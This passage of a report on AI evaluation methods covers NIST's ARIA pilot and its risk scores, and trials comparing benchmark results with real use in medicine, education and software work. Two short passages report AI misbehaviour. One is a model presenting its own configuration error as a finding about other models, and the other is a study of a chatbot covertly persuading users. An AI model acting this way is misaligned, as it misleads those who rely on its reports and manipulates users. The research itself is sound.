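| CIRCLE | A stakeholder's concern | In sequence, with automated and human tests side by side | No fixed rule | Optional |
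| TEVV-Athlon | The organisation's objectives | In sequence | Apparently up to the organisation | Apparently up to the organisation |

The four levels have had the most practical use. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* reports that eight nonprofits are working with them in a programme the Fund runs with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. It expresses confidence that the approach is helping them design better tools, but gives no supporting figures. The Letrus trial shows that an impact evaluation of an AI product is feasible, but it does not show that going through the other three levels first leads to better decisions.

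Weidinger and colleagues sorted other people's evaluations of real systems into the three layers and found few beyond the capability layer. CIRCLE and context specification remain proposals with invented examples. Their developers are building a test environment at Virginia State University where organisations could try such scenarios with real users, and Holmes and colleagues say their method needs to be tested under real limits on time, staff and budget. TEVV-Athlon is still a draft, but in an earlier pilot, ARIA, NIST tested the same chatbots with fixed prompts, red teaming and field tests.

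An evaluator can combine these designs. It makes sense to start with people's concerns, as in CIRCLE, because they determine which technical tests are worth running. If one of those tests reveals a serious failure that users couldn't reasonably be expected to catch, the evaluation should stop, as in the four levels. A wrong drug dose on a patient helpline is a good reason to stop. The evaluation can probably continue after a clumsy quiz question that any teacher would rewrite, and a field test would show whether teachers do rewrite it.

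Comparison groups are easier to neglect, even in designs that focus on people. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a four-stage design that defines an AI system's utility as the change in what a person can do:

*U* = *C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>,

where *C* is a set of measures of the person's abilities. The "before" value can be either the person's ability before using the system or their ability without its help at the time of the later test. They call the result a counterfactual change, but neither value shows what would have happened if the person had never had the system.

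Suppose pupils score 50 on an essay test before they get an AI writing tool. At the end of term they score 80 with the tool and 60 without it. The formula gives a utility of 20 points for immediate help, or 10 points for progress over the term. If similar pupils who never had the tool went from 50 to 62, the pupils who used it learned slightly less than they would have without it.

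## Can technical and social results be added up into one score?

An evaluation that combines scripted tests, red teaming and field tests produces several results, which a hospital or school must use to make one decision. A meaningful single score would make that decision easier. NIST tried to produce one in the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a research programme on what happens when people use AI systems in controlled but realistic conditions. It planned a single suite of metrics for both "technical and societal robustness".

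### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's report on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: a television guide had to avoid plot spoilers, a meal planner had to respect users' diets, and a travel planner had to stick to the facts.

Besides red teaming and field testing, NIST ran model tests, in which it used a script to send fixed prompts. For example, it asked the television guide about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode, and asked the travel planner how its advice would change for someone in a wheelchair.

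Each scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application could and couldn't reveal. An application violated it by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content, so a television guide that refused to discuss television would fail. Seven trained annotators read 508 dialogues and recorded 1,582 annotations, 964 of them about risk. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

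It was often hard to tell whether an application had violated its guardrail. NIST counted 185 initial answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". The other 223 had no verdict because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question. After calibration, in which annotators discuss difficult cases and try to agree, there were 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Counting only "yes" and "no" answers, the violation rate fell from 29% to 18%. But the initial rate was only 19% as a share of all 964 initial answers, so the apparent improvement depends mostly on how one counts the undecided cases.

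*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results, using ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. It presents scores for three applications. Application A planned travel, B was the television guide and C planned meals. NIST says comparisons between their scores are not meaningful, because the tasks differ and the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

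In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Other evaluators may now copy the approach, so it is more important to understand how the pilot's scores work.

### How a measurement tree works

NIST's instrument for combining the results is the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It is a *measurement tree*, a diagram in which each level summarises the one below. The leaves at the bottom are individual data points, such as one field tester's rating. Every node above them has a score and a rule for calculating it. If node *v* has the nodes *c*₁ to *c*ₖ directly below it, its score is

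*s*(*v*) = *f*ᵥ(*s*(*c*₁), …, *s*(*c*ₖ)),

where *f*ᵥ is the rule for that node. The rule could be a mean or a maximum, and different nodes can have different rules. Greenberg and colleagues also redraw Stanford's HELM benchmark as a measurement tree. Many ordinary benchmarks already combine results in layers like this, but the published score often hides the layers.

In the pilot, NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. It combined the answers to each question, then combined the questions into one score from annotators and one from users. The average of those two became the score for red teaming or field testing. Model testing had only an annotator score, because no human user was involved. The root, at the top of the tree, took the highest of the three:

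*s*(root) = max(*s*(model testing), *s*(red teaming), *s*(field testing)).

NIST calls the result a "validity and reliability" risk score, where validity means how well the application's output met the requirements of its intended use. Messick used "validity" to mean the soundness of the conclusions people draw from a score. CoRIx has yet to be validated in Messick's sense, and Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation as future work. NIST also decided which questions belonged to the construct after testing ended, though it may do this at the design stage in future.

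The original plan had no overall total. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) proposed showing four kinds of risk side by side at the top, with the maximum one level down. The published trees cover only one kind of risk, so its maximum became the root. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a set of slides for prospective participants, likewise defines the score as the whole tree.

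### One application, two different problems

Application B, the television guide, scored 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing. Its root score is therefore 4.29. Taking the mean instead would give 3.38.

The field-testing score also depends on how the testers' ratings are combined. Field testers' ratings of B were 5.00 for unhelpfulness, 5.00 for incompleteness, 5.00 for dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.00 for revealing spoilers. NIST took the median, 5.00, and averaged it with the annotators' 3.58 to get 4.29. Using the mean of the five ratings, 3.33, would reduce the field-testing score to 3.46.

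| Rule for the field testers' five ratings | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as in the pilot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Mean | 2.29 | 3.55 | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.10 |

The second row and both figures in the last column are recalculations from the published scores, not figures NIST reported. With the mean, red teaming becomes the highest risk. A developer with time for one improvement would then work on protecting spoilers from attackers, whereas under the original score they would work on making the answers more helpful and complete.

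Both rules are defensible. A median stops one extreme rating from dominating, but it ignores how good the better ratings are. B's median would still be 5.00 if its scores for inaccuracy and spoilers had both been 4.90. A mean counts those two good results, but lets them offset answers that people found unhelpful.

The spoiler rating needs checking whichever rule NIST uses. Field testers gave B the best possible score, while annotators scored guardrail violations in the field tests at 3.26. A person who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, whereas the annotators had reference material. The annotators also counted withheld information as a violation, which the field testers' question did not cover. An evaluator could tell which explanation is right by reading the conversations, but not by averaging the two scores.

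### Equal weights can be very unequal

By default, the design document gives equal weight to all the scores that feed into a mean, which gives some questions much more influence than others. In the red teaming of application B, annotators answered nine questions and red teamers answered two. Each group contributed half the score, so each annotator question counted for 5.6% of it and each red-teamer question for 25%. A red teamer's opinion about whether the information was irrelevant therefore had four and a half times the weight of the annotators' findings on guardrail violations.

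If B's guardrail score in red teaming rose from 5.40 to the maximum of 10 and nothing else changed, its red-teaming score would rise only from 3.55 to 3.80, and the root score would stay at 4.29. In practice, the red teamers would probably also report more successful attacks, which could raise the root score, but only if they noticed that their attacks had worked.

Schwartz and colleagues wanted the tree to keep strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another, as usually happens with totals. Taking the maximum at the top of the pilot's tree prevents this, but the means used lower down still allow it.

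Converting answers to a common scale also affects their weights. Field testers answered some questions on a seven-point scale and others on a four-point scale. When both are converted to run from 0 to 10, one step on the seven-point scale changes the score by 1.67, and one step on the four-point scale changes it by 3.33. A tester who moves from "disagree" to "agree" about spoilers therefore changes the score as much as one who moves two steps on helpfulness.

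Leaving a question out of the score gives it a weight of zero. The pilot's questionnaire asked field testers whether they trusted the application and whether they were likely to cook the meal or take the trip, but none of these answers went into the published trees. They were the closest the pilot came to measuring what people would do with the advice. The overall score therefore combines technical results with users' opinions of the output but includes little about the output's effects.

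Other questions had weight but may have added little information. In field testing, the annotators' scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications. Since the applications performed such different tasks, these similar scores may reflect how annotators used the scale more than how the applications behaved. These were still the highest annotator scores in field testing for all three applications.

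### When scripts and users disagree

Application C, the meal planner, scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its root score is also 6.30, although field testers' own ratings came to only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators could see, that the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or that the script may not have resembled real meal planning.

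Some of the published scores help to separate these explanations, because annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted and field-test conversations.

| What annotators scored for application C | Scripted prompts | Field tests |
|---|---|---|
| Did not work as claimed | 9.00 | 1.88 |
| Did not address the request | 7.00 | 2.92 |
| Violated the guardrail | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Gave out-of-date information | 4.24 | 5.12 |
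| Would dissatisfy the user | 5.95 | 1.79 |
| Mean | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The field-test mean is also a recalculation. NIST's own annotator score for these tests, which includes two more questions, is 3.56. On the five shared questions, the annotators found far fewer problems in the field tests, so users' failure to notice faults probably explains only a small part of the gap. The exception is out-of-date information, which annotators scored at 5.12 in the field tests and users would find hard to detect.

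The script is a more likely cause. One prompt began "Actually, this is what I meant", and another was a complaint that cheese was missing from the ingredients. An application that treated each prompt separately could easily misinterpret both. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that C's high scores came from small samples.

Still, the scripted failures could reveal dangers to a few people whom the field tests missed, even if the meal planner satisfies almost everyone else. The script asked for a meal for someone with coeliac disease, which affects about 1% of people. If NIST had recruited its 19 field testers at random, it would have had only about a 17% chance of including anyone with the condition.

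Taking the maximum draws attention to a possible danger like this, but it tends to exaggerate risk when samples are small. If three tests each had a true risk of 3 and a standard error of 1, the highest of their three scores would average about 3.85. A mean would avoid that bias, but C's mean would be 4.16, which reflects neither the risk in scripted conversations nor the risk in ordinary ones. Before relying on either figure, an evaluator should run more scripted conversations and recruit some field testers with food allergies or coeliac disease.

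### Other ways to combine results

The rule matters most when an organisation has to choose between systems that do the same job. The scores below are for three imaginary meal planners that took the same tests.

| Rule | Planner X | Planner Y | Planner Z | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (model testing, red teaming, field testing) | 1, 6, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | No clear winner |
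| Mean | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.33 | X |
| Mean, with red teaming counted twice | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.25 | Z |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Mean, after rejecting any score above 5 | Rejected | 4.00 | 3.33 | Z |

A weighted sum or mean lets an organisation give some tests more importance than others. But no set of weights makes Y the sole winner, even though it is the only planner with no score above 4. Whatever the weights, Y's weighted mean is 4, and at least one of the other two planners has a weighted mean of 4 or less. An organisation that wants to avoid a serious weakness in any area can't express that preference just by adjusting the weights.

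Scriven had a different objection to numerical weights. Many minor criteria can together outweigh a crucial one. For example, a meal planner's allergy risk might have a weight of 5, and ten minor inconveniences, such as slow replies, might each have a weight of 1. A planner with the worst possible allergy score of 10 and no inconveniences gets a weighted mean of 3.33. One with no allergy risk but scores of 6 for every inconvenience gets 4.00, so the dangerous planner looks better. A larger weight for allergies would fix this case, but adding more minor criteria could bring the problem back.

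Scriven preferred to sort criteria into a few levels of importance without turning those levels into numbers. The evaluator first rejects any option that fails an essential criterion, then compares how well the remaining options do at each level. If two options are still close, the evaluator compares them directly. This method prevents slow replies from outweighing an allergy risk, but it takes more judgement than arithmetic does and may not produce a winner.

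Minimum standards, like the limit of 5 in the table, also stop a system from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. However, they can let a tiny difference decide the outcome. A planner that scores 4.9 passes and one that scores 5.1 fails, even if repeating the tests could reverse the results. Evaluators therefore need to know how uncertain the scores are before they set limits. NIST does not set limits in its evaluations and leaves that to others.

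A veto goes further by rejecting a system on a single finding. For example, an organisation might reject any meal planner that gives someone with a nut allergy a recipe containing nuts. But the result depends heavily on how much testing the evaluator does. If a planner makes this mistake in one recipe out of 500, a test of 100 recipes has an 18% chance of catching it, and a test of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Vetoes are therefore fair only if every system gets the same amount of testing, and passing a short test is weak evidence of safety.

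The last option is a profile, which reports the separate scores without a total. One system is clearly better only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Greenberg and colleagues define an ordering of this kind for trees with the same structure and rules, and prove that it is partial, meaning it can leave some pairs unranked. X, Y and Z are an example. A profile shows the decision-maker where they differ, but the decision-maker still has to choose between them.

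### Weights are value judgements

A weight determines how much of one harm people should accept to avoid some of another. The hospital that had to choose a setting for its chatbot can use a weighted sum to show this. Per 1,000 people, its options were 2 missed urgent cases and 300 unnecessary emergency visits (cautious), 5 and 150 (middle), or 12 and 60 (relaxed). If one missed case is as bad as *k* unnecessary visits, the total harm of a setting is

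*k* × (missed cases) + (unnecessary visits).

The relaxed setting has the lowest total if *k* is below about 13, the middle setting if *k* is between 13 and 50, and the cautious setting if *k* is above 50.

Research can help the hospital choose *k* by measuring how often a missed case leads to death or disability, and how much an extra visit delays other patients. But no study can determine how many people should wait longer so that one person avoids a stroke. Setting *k* to 1 because equal weights seem neutral would treat a missed heart attack as no worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. This choice raises the question of who should have a say, as did the disagreement between patients and nurses about the settings.

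People don't always need to agree on an exact weight. If the nurses thought *k* should be 15 and the patients thought it should be 45, both values would lead to the middle setting. An evaluator can calculate the range of weights that leads to each decision, then ask people which range their preferred weight falls in. This is usually easier than getting them to agree on a number.

NIST may eventually let users of its scores make some of these choices. *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a GovCIO Media & Research article based on an interview with NIST's Mark Przybocki, reports that future versions would let agencies and industries adapt robustness scores to their own risk tolerance. A hospital and a television company have good reasons to choose different weights. But if each reports only a total, nobody can tell whether a difference between their scores comes from the systems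 or the weights.

### What a total is good for

Przybocki says that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe a complex AI system, but also describes the tree as a way to zoom out to a high-level score. That score can be useful for monitoring one application over time. If the tests, rules and weights stay the same, a rise in the total is a reason to look further down the tree for the cause. The maximum works poorly for this because it doesn't change when a lower score gets worse but stays below it. If application B's model-testing score rose from 2.29 to 4.20, its maximum would stay at 4.29, while its mean would rise from 3.38 to 4.01.

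A total can also help an organisation with fifty possible products decide which to examine first. The organisation should apply any vetoes before calculating the totals, but mistakes at this stage matter less if it tests the shortlisted products properly. Managers choosing between two imperfect systems will weigh the results in some way even without a formula, and writing the weights down lets patients or staff object to them.

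Greenberg and colleagues hope that the openness of measurement trees will make scores harder to game. Publishing the rules makes it easier for outsiders to spot a convenient choice of weights, but it also lets developers see which changes would improve their score. If the score is the maximum of several test results, for example, a developer gains nothing by improving any result except the worst one.

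Evaluators who publish a total should therefore also publish the separate scores, and recalculate the total under other reasonable rules. Readers would then know that application B's overall risk could be from 3.10 to 4.29 under the rules tried here, and that its biggest problem could be either unhelpful answers or weak protection against attack.

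## Do systems that do well on tests do well when people use them?

Some do, but a good test score does not reliably predict how much a system will help people. NIST's pilot scores did not measure whether people would cook the meals or take the trips. Randomised experiments can measure what people do with a system's output and how they would have managed without it. The most informative ones also test the system alone on the same task, which shows how much of its ability carries over when people use it.

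### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment of this kind at Oxford. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

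Participants used one of three language models, chosen at random, or were in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
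| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People without the chatbots had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with them, and succeeded a little under half the time. The chatbots made no significant difference to where people decided to seek care.

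The first three rows of the table show two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the models named one 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate was at least another 34 points lower when participants gave their own answers.

The models did worse in conversation partly because participants left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of these facts, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

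Participants also failed to use correct suggestions, perhaps because they had no good way to recognise them. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Medical training doesn't always solve this problem. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both experiments, the AI did better alone than the doctors using it.

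The Oxford participants received £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable.

### Could cheaper tests have predicted the result?

Experiments with hundreds of people are expensive, so the Oxford researchers checked whether two cheaper methods would have revealed the same problem. One was to test the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using the model got that scenario right.

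They also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulations also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. A line relating people's accuracy to simulated patients' accuracy would have a slope of 1 if the two rose together point for point. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, with wide margins of error.

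The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people vary more. Schwartz and Waters (2026) call this variation "user entropy" in *Real-World AI Evaluation* and argue that most model tests treat it as noise to remove, although it can determine whether a deployment succeeds.

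### Where AI clearly helped

Other experiments have found large benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 medical students each diagnosed three cases. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

These students probably had a better idea than the Oxford participants of which symptoms mattered and which suggestions made sense. The difficulty of the cases also made a difference. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. None of the students without a model diagnosed it correctly, while 85.3% of those with one did. The Oxford scenarios were about common conditions, and people could already do fairly well on them with a search engine. A chatbot may therefore help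 most with problems that people can't solve by other means, even if it is equally accurate on problems they can solve without it.

The way a chatbot conducts the conversation can also help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions that guided them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about as safe. Participants who had structured conversations were also more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But they were surveyed right after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the appointments went better.

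*Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) cites randomised trials of AI tutors in Nigeria and Ghana. Pupils gained in both, and teachers remained present and involved. The trials support using such tutors alongside teachers, but they don't show how pupils would do with only the AI tutor.

### Better practice, worse exam results

People can also rely on AI too much. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 (2023). They did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that both groups took without AI.

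Another group of pupils used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away answers. Compared with pupils without AI, they did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam. Both groups with AI used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how pupils used it, which the designers could influence.

Both versions would score about the same on a benchmark of maths questions. Even a test with pupils would have missed the harm if it had ended with the practice session. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "temporal collapse" for this mistake of treating performance with AI at one moment as evidence of lasting ability.

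People can ignore good advice and rely too much on bad advice from the same system. One Oxford participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A warning to be sceptical might have helped that person, but it could also make others reject correct advice.

### Skilled work

Professional work often comes with unclear instructions and no answer key. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch scored the results by the standards it expects of employees. In October 2026, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

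A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knew the subject would have had to spot the error, which reduces the time saved.

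Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a November round with newer models. The two models in the title roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

An employer who chose by the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, so another employer might find a different gap, or find that the other model does better. Epoch's results show how a more realistic test can change a ranking, but they don't measure how much the models help staff, because Epoch tested the models working alone.

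In a 2025 randomised trial, the research group METR measured whether AI made experienced software developers faster. METR gave 16 developers 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say AI helped them.

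Those developers used tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR published early results with newer tools. Developers who returned from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included a small slowdown. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit may have been larger.

Finishing each task sooner might not reduce a person's workload. Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of a workplace where generative AI added work instead of freeing up time. Employees took on a wider range of duties and handled several AI tasks at once, and their work became more intense and fragmented. A trial that timed single tasks would not have measured these changes.

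### Tests can mislead in either direction

Unrepresentative tests can make a system look better than it is. One of Mondal and Bhardwaj's examples is a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the hospital records software company Epic, had done well in internal validation. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. They collected 28 cases of a gap between benchmarks and usefulness, in fields from law to software, but didn't count the systems that worked as well as their tests suggested, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

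Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated an earlier test in which AI had often underestimated how urgently patients needed care. It used 17 new scenarios and five models. The models gave the right recommendation 63.6% of the time when prompts resembled exam questions and 70.1% of the time when they resembled messages from patients.

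A test can also exaggerate a danger. Many experiments have found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, but nearly all of them paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about.

They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the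 end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no measure, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it rarely happened. Only 3.4% of conversations in the covert group mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features halfway through to encourage talk about the economy.

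But rarity explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument had moved those people as much as the open conversation did, the average change would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. The covert arguments were also much weaker. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

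The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time. The two kinds of persuasion differed in openness and length as well as duration, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. In a side experiment about social media, a chatbot's effect on opinion fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks, so some of the 21-point change would probably fade too. Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence that the covert effect grew from week to week.

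A company that was less subtle, or that trained its model to persuade, might have more influence, but it would also be easier to catch. Even in this experiment, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. To estimate the risk from persuasion, evaluators need to know both how often people encounter it and how well it works.

### Accurate predictions that changed little

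Sometimes people believe a system's correct answer but can't do much about it. Wisconsin's early-warning system, which does not use generative AI, predicts which pupils are likely to drop out so that schools can help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of its results.

The system accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether it helped pupils, the researchers compared those just above and just below the cut-offs for its risk categories. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that officials could direct help about as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts.

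A school's resources can limit the value of a prediction. Suppose a school has enough counsellors to help 20 pupils, and that this help keeps in school a quarter of those who would otherwise drop out. If 60% of the pupils the system picks would otherwise drop out, the counsellors keep three of them in school. A perfect system would raise that to five. Doubling the counsellors and keeping the original system would raise it to six. If counselling didn't work, neither change would help.

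Other technology has run into similar limits. Peru gave out about 900,000 laptops over a decade, and Olsen and Thomas report no measurable effect on reading, maths or enrolment. They blame a lack of electricity, internet access, teacher capacity and links to the curriculum. AI tutors need all of these too, and often a faster connection.

### Will better models close the gaps?

Several of these studies used models that are now old, so newer ones would probably do better. How much better depends on what caused the gap.

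| Cause of the gap | Would a better model help? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave out important facts | Yes, if it asks for them | A structured set of questions |
| Users ignore correct advice | Partly, if it makes fewer wrong suggestions and explains the right one clearly | Training, or a person to ask |
| Users rely on the system too much | It would make fewer mistakes, but users might check or practise less | Hints instead of answers, and time without AI |
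| The institution can't act on the output | Very little | More staff, money or equipment |
| The test doesn't resemble real use | No, because the score would still be a poor guide | Tests with real users and tasks |

The best evidence that good test results carry over to real use comes from work that AI can do from start to finish. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects than their predecessors, to a standard that a paying client would accept. When AI does a whole job, fewer errors can arise from back-and-forth with a user, but someone still has to describe the job properly and decide whether to accept the result.

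Medical advice is harder to improve this way, because the patient has to supply the facts and act on the answer. The models in the Oxford study already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much. Working alone, Llama 3 did this best of the three models and Command R+ did it worst, but in conversation with people Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often. The differences in conversation were within the margin of error, but they provide no evidence that the model that scored best on its own was the most useful to people.

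A model that was better at questioning patients could help more. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared language models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases that required questioning a simulated patient. The doctors got 48% right and the models 27%, and the doctors asked fewer questions. This suggests that models still needed to get much better at taking a medical history. However, the Oxford results are a reason to doubt that simulated patients behave like real ones.

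In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers respond to the objection that the models they tested are out of date. They say studies of newer models for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest that the same problems remain. Those studies are weaker evidence if they tested models without real users, especially since prompt wording can change the results.

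Repeating the Oxford experiment with current models would better test whether better models are enough. If they are, people using them should name relevant conditions nearly as often as the models do alone, and more often than people with a search engine. If people still name relevant conditions only about a third of the time, developers should concentrate on how the chatbot asks questions and presents its advice. The researchers could test that approach by giving some participants the same model with a structured set of questions.

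## What happened when organisations tried to evaluate AI both ways?

Researchers set up most of the experiments on chatbots and AI tutors. Organisations that build or buy AI seldom publish what they learned from combining technical tests with evidence from the people affected. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that independent evaluations are comparatively rare even for AI systems that governments already use. Some evidence comes from a mentoring programme for AI developers, and much better evidence comes from the city of Amsterdam.

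### Twelve projects in a mentoring programme

*Beyond technical adequacy* (Gans Combe, 2025), an article in the journal *Evaluation*, studied 12 organisations working on AI systems. All belonged to Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, a programme that pairs developers with expert mentors and is part of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

Gans Combe interviewed 18 people, including project leaders and technical staff, observed 96 hours of mentoring and examined four projects closely. The study also drew on documents about 450 other uses of AI in Europe, North America, Asia and Africa. Its design borrowed from developmental, realistic and empowerment evaluation, so criteria could change along the way and participants helped to judge their own work. Gans Combe derived five principles from the results.

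| Principle | In plain words | Supporting evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic pluralism | Use several kinds of evidence, including what users say | 16 of the 18 people interviewed had at first relied only on technical measures |
| Democratic authority | Let the people affected help set the criteria | On 23 occasions, community members raised criteria that experts had missed |
| Contextual responsiveness | Fit the evaluation to the place and the organisation | Hierarchical organisations needed senior managers to endorse any change |
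| Temporal sensitivity | Keep evaluating, and revise the criteria as you learn | Every organisation added three to seven criteria within six months |
| Reflexive critique | Question the evaluation itself | Successful projects discussed their evaluation methods three times as often as technically focused ones |

One of the four main projects was an assistant that answered employees' questions from a European company's own documents. It was 97% accurate on standard benchmarks, but only 34% of stakeholders were satisfied with it. One participant said that the answers were right but felt "cold and disconnected from our team culture", and that people stopped using the assistant. The company started with two evaluation criteria, accuracy and speed, and ended with nine.

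The researchers also built a tool to check whether such an assistant's answers matched the documents it had retrieved. Technical staff wanted precision scores, business staff wanted to know why the system behaved as it did, and the tool ended up providing both.

Another project was an avatar that translates text into sign language. It was 94% accurate across all its test cases, but 78% of its training data came from urban signers. A project manager reported that it "signed like someone from the city", which could make deaf people in rural areas feel excluded. The team had been checking for 8 kinds of bias and added 12 more.

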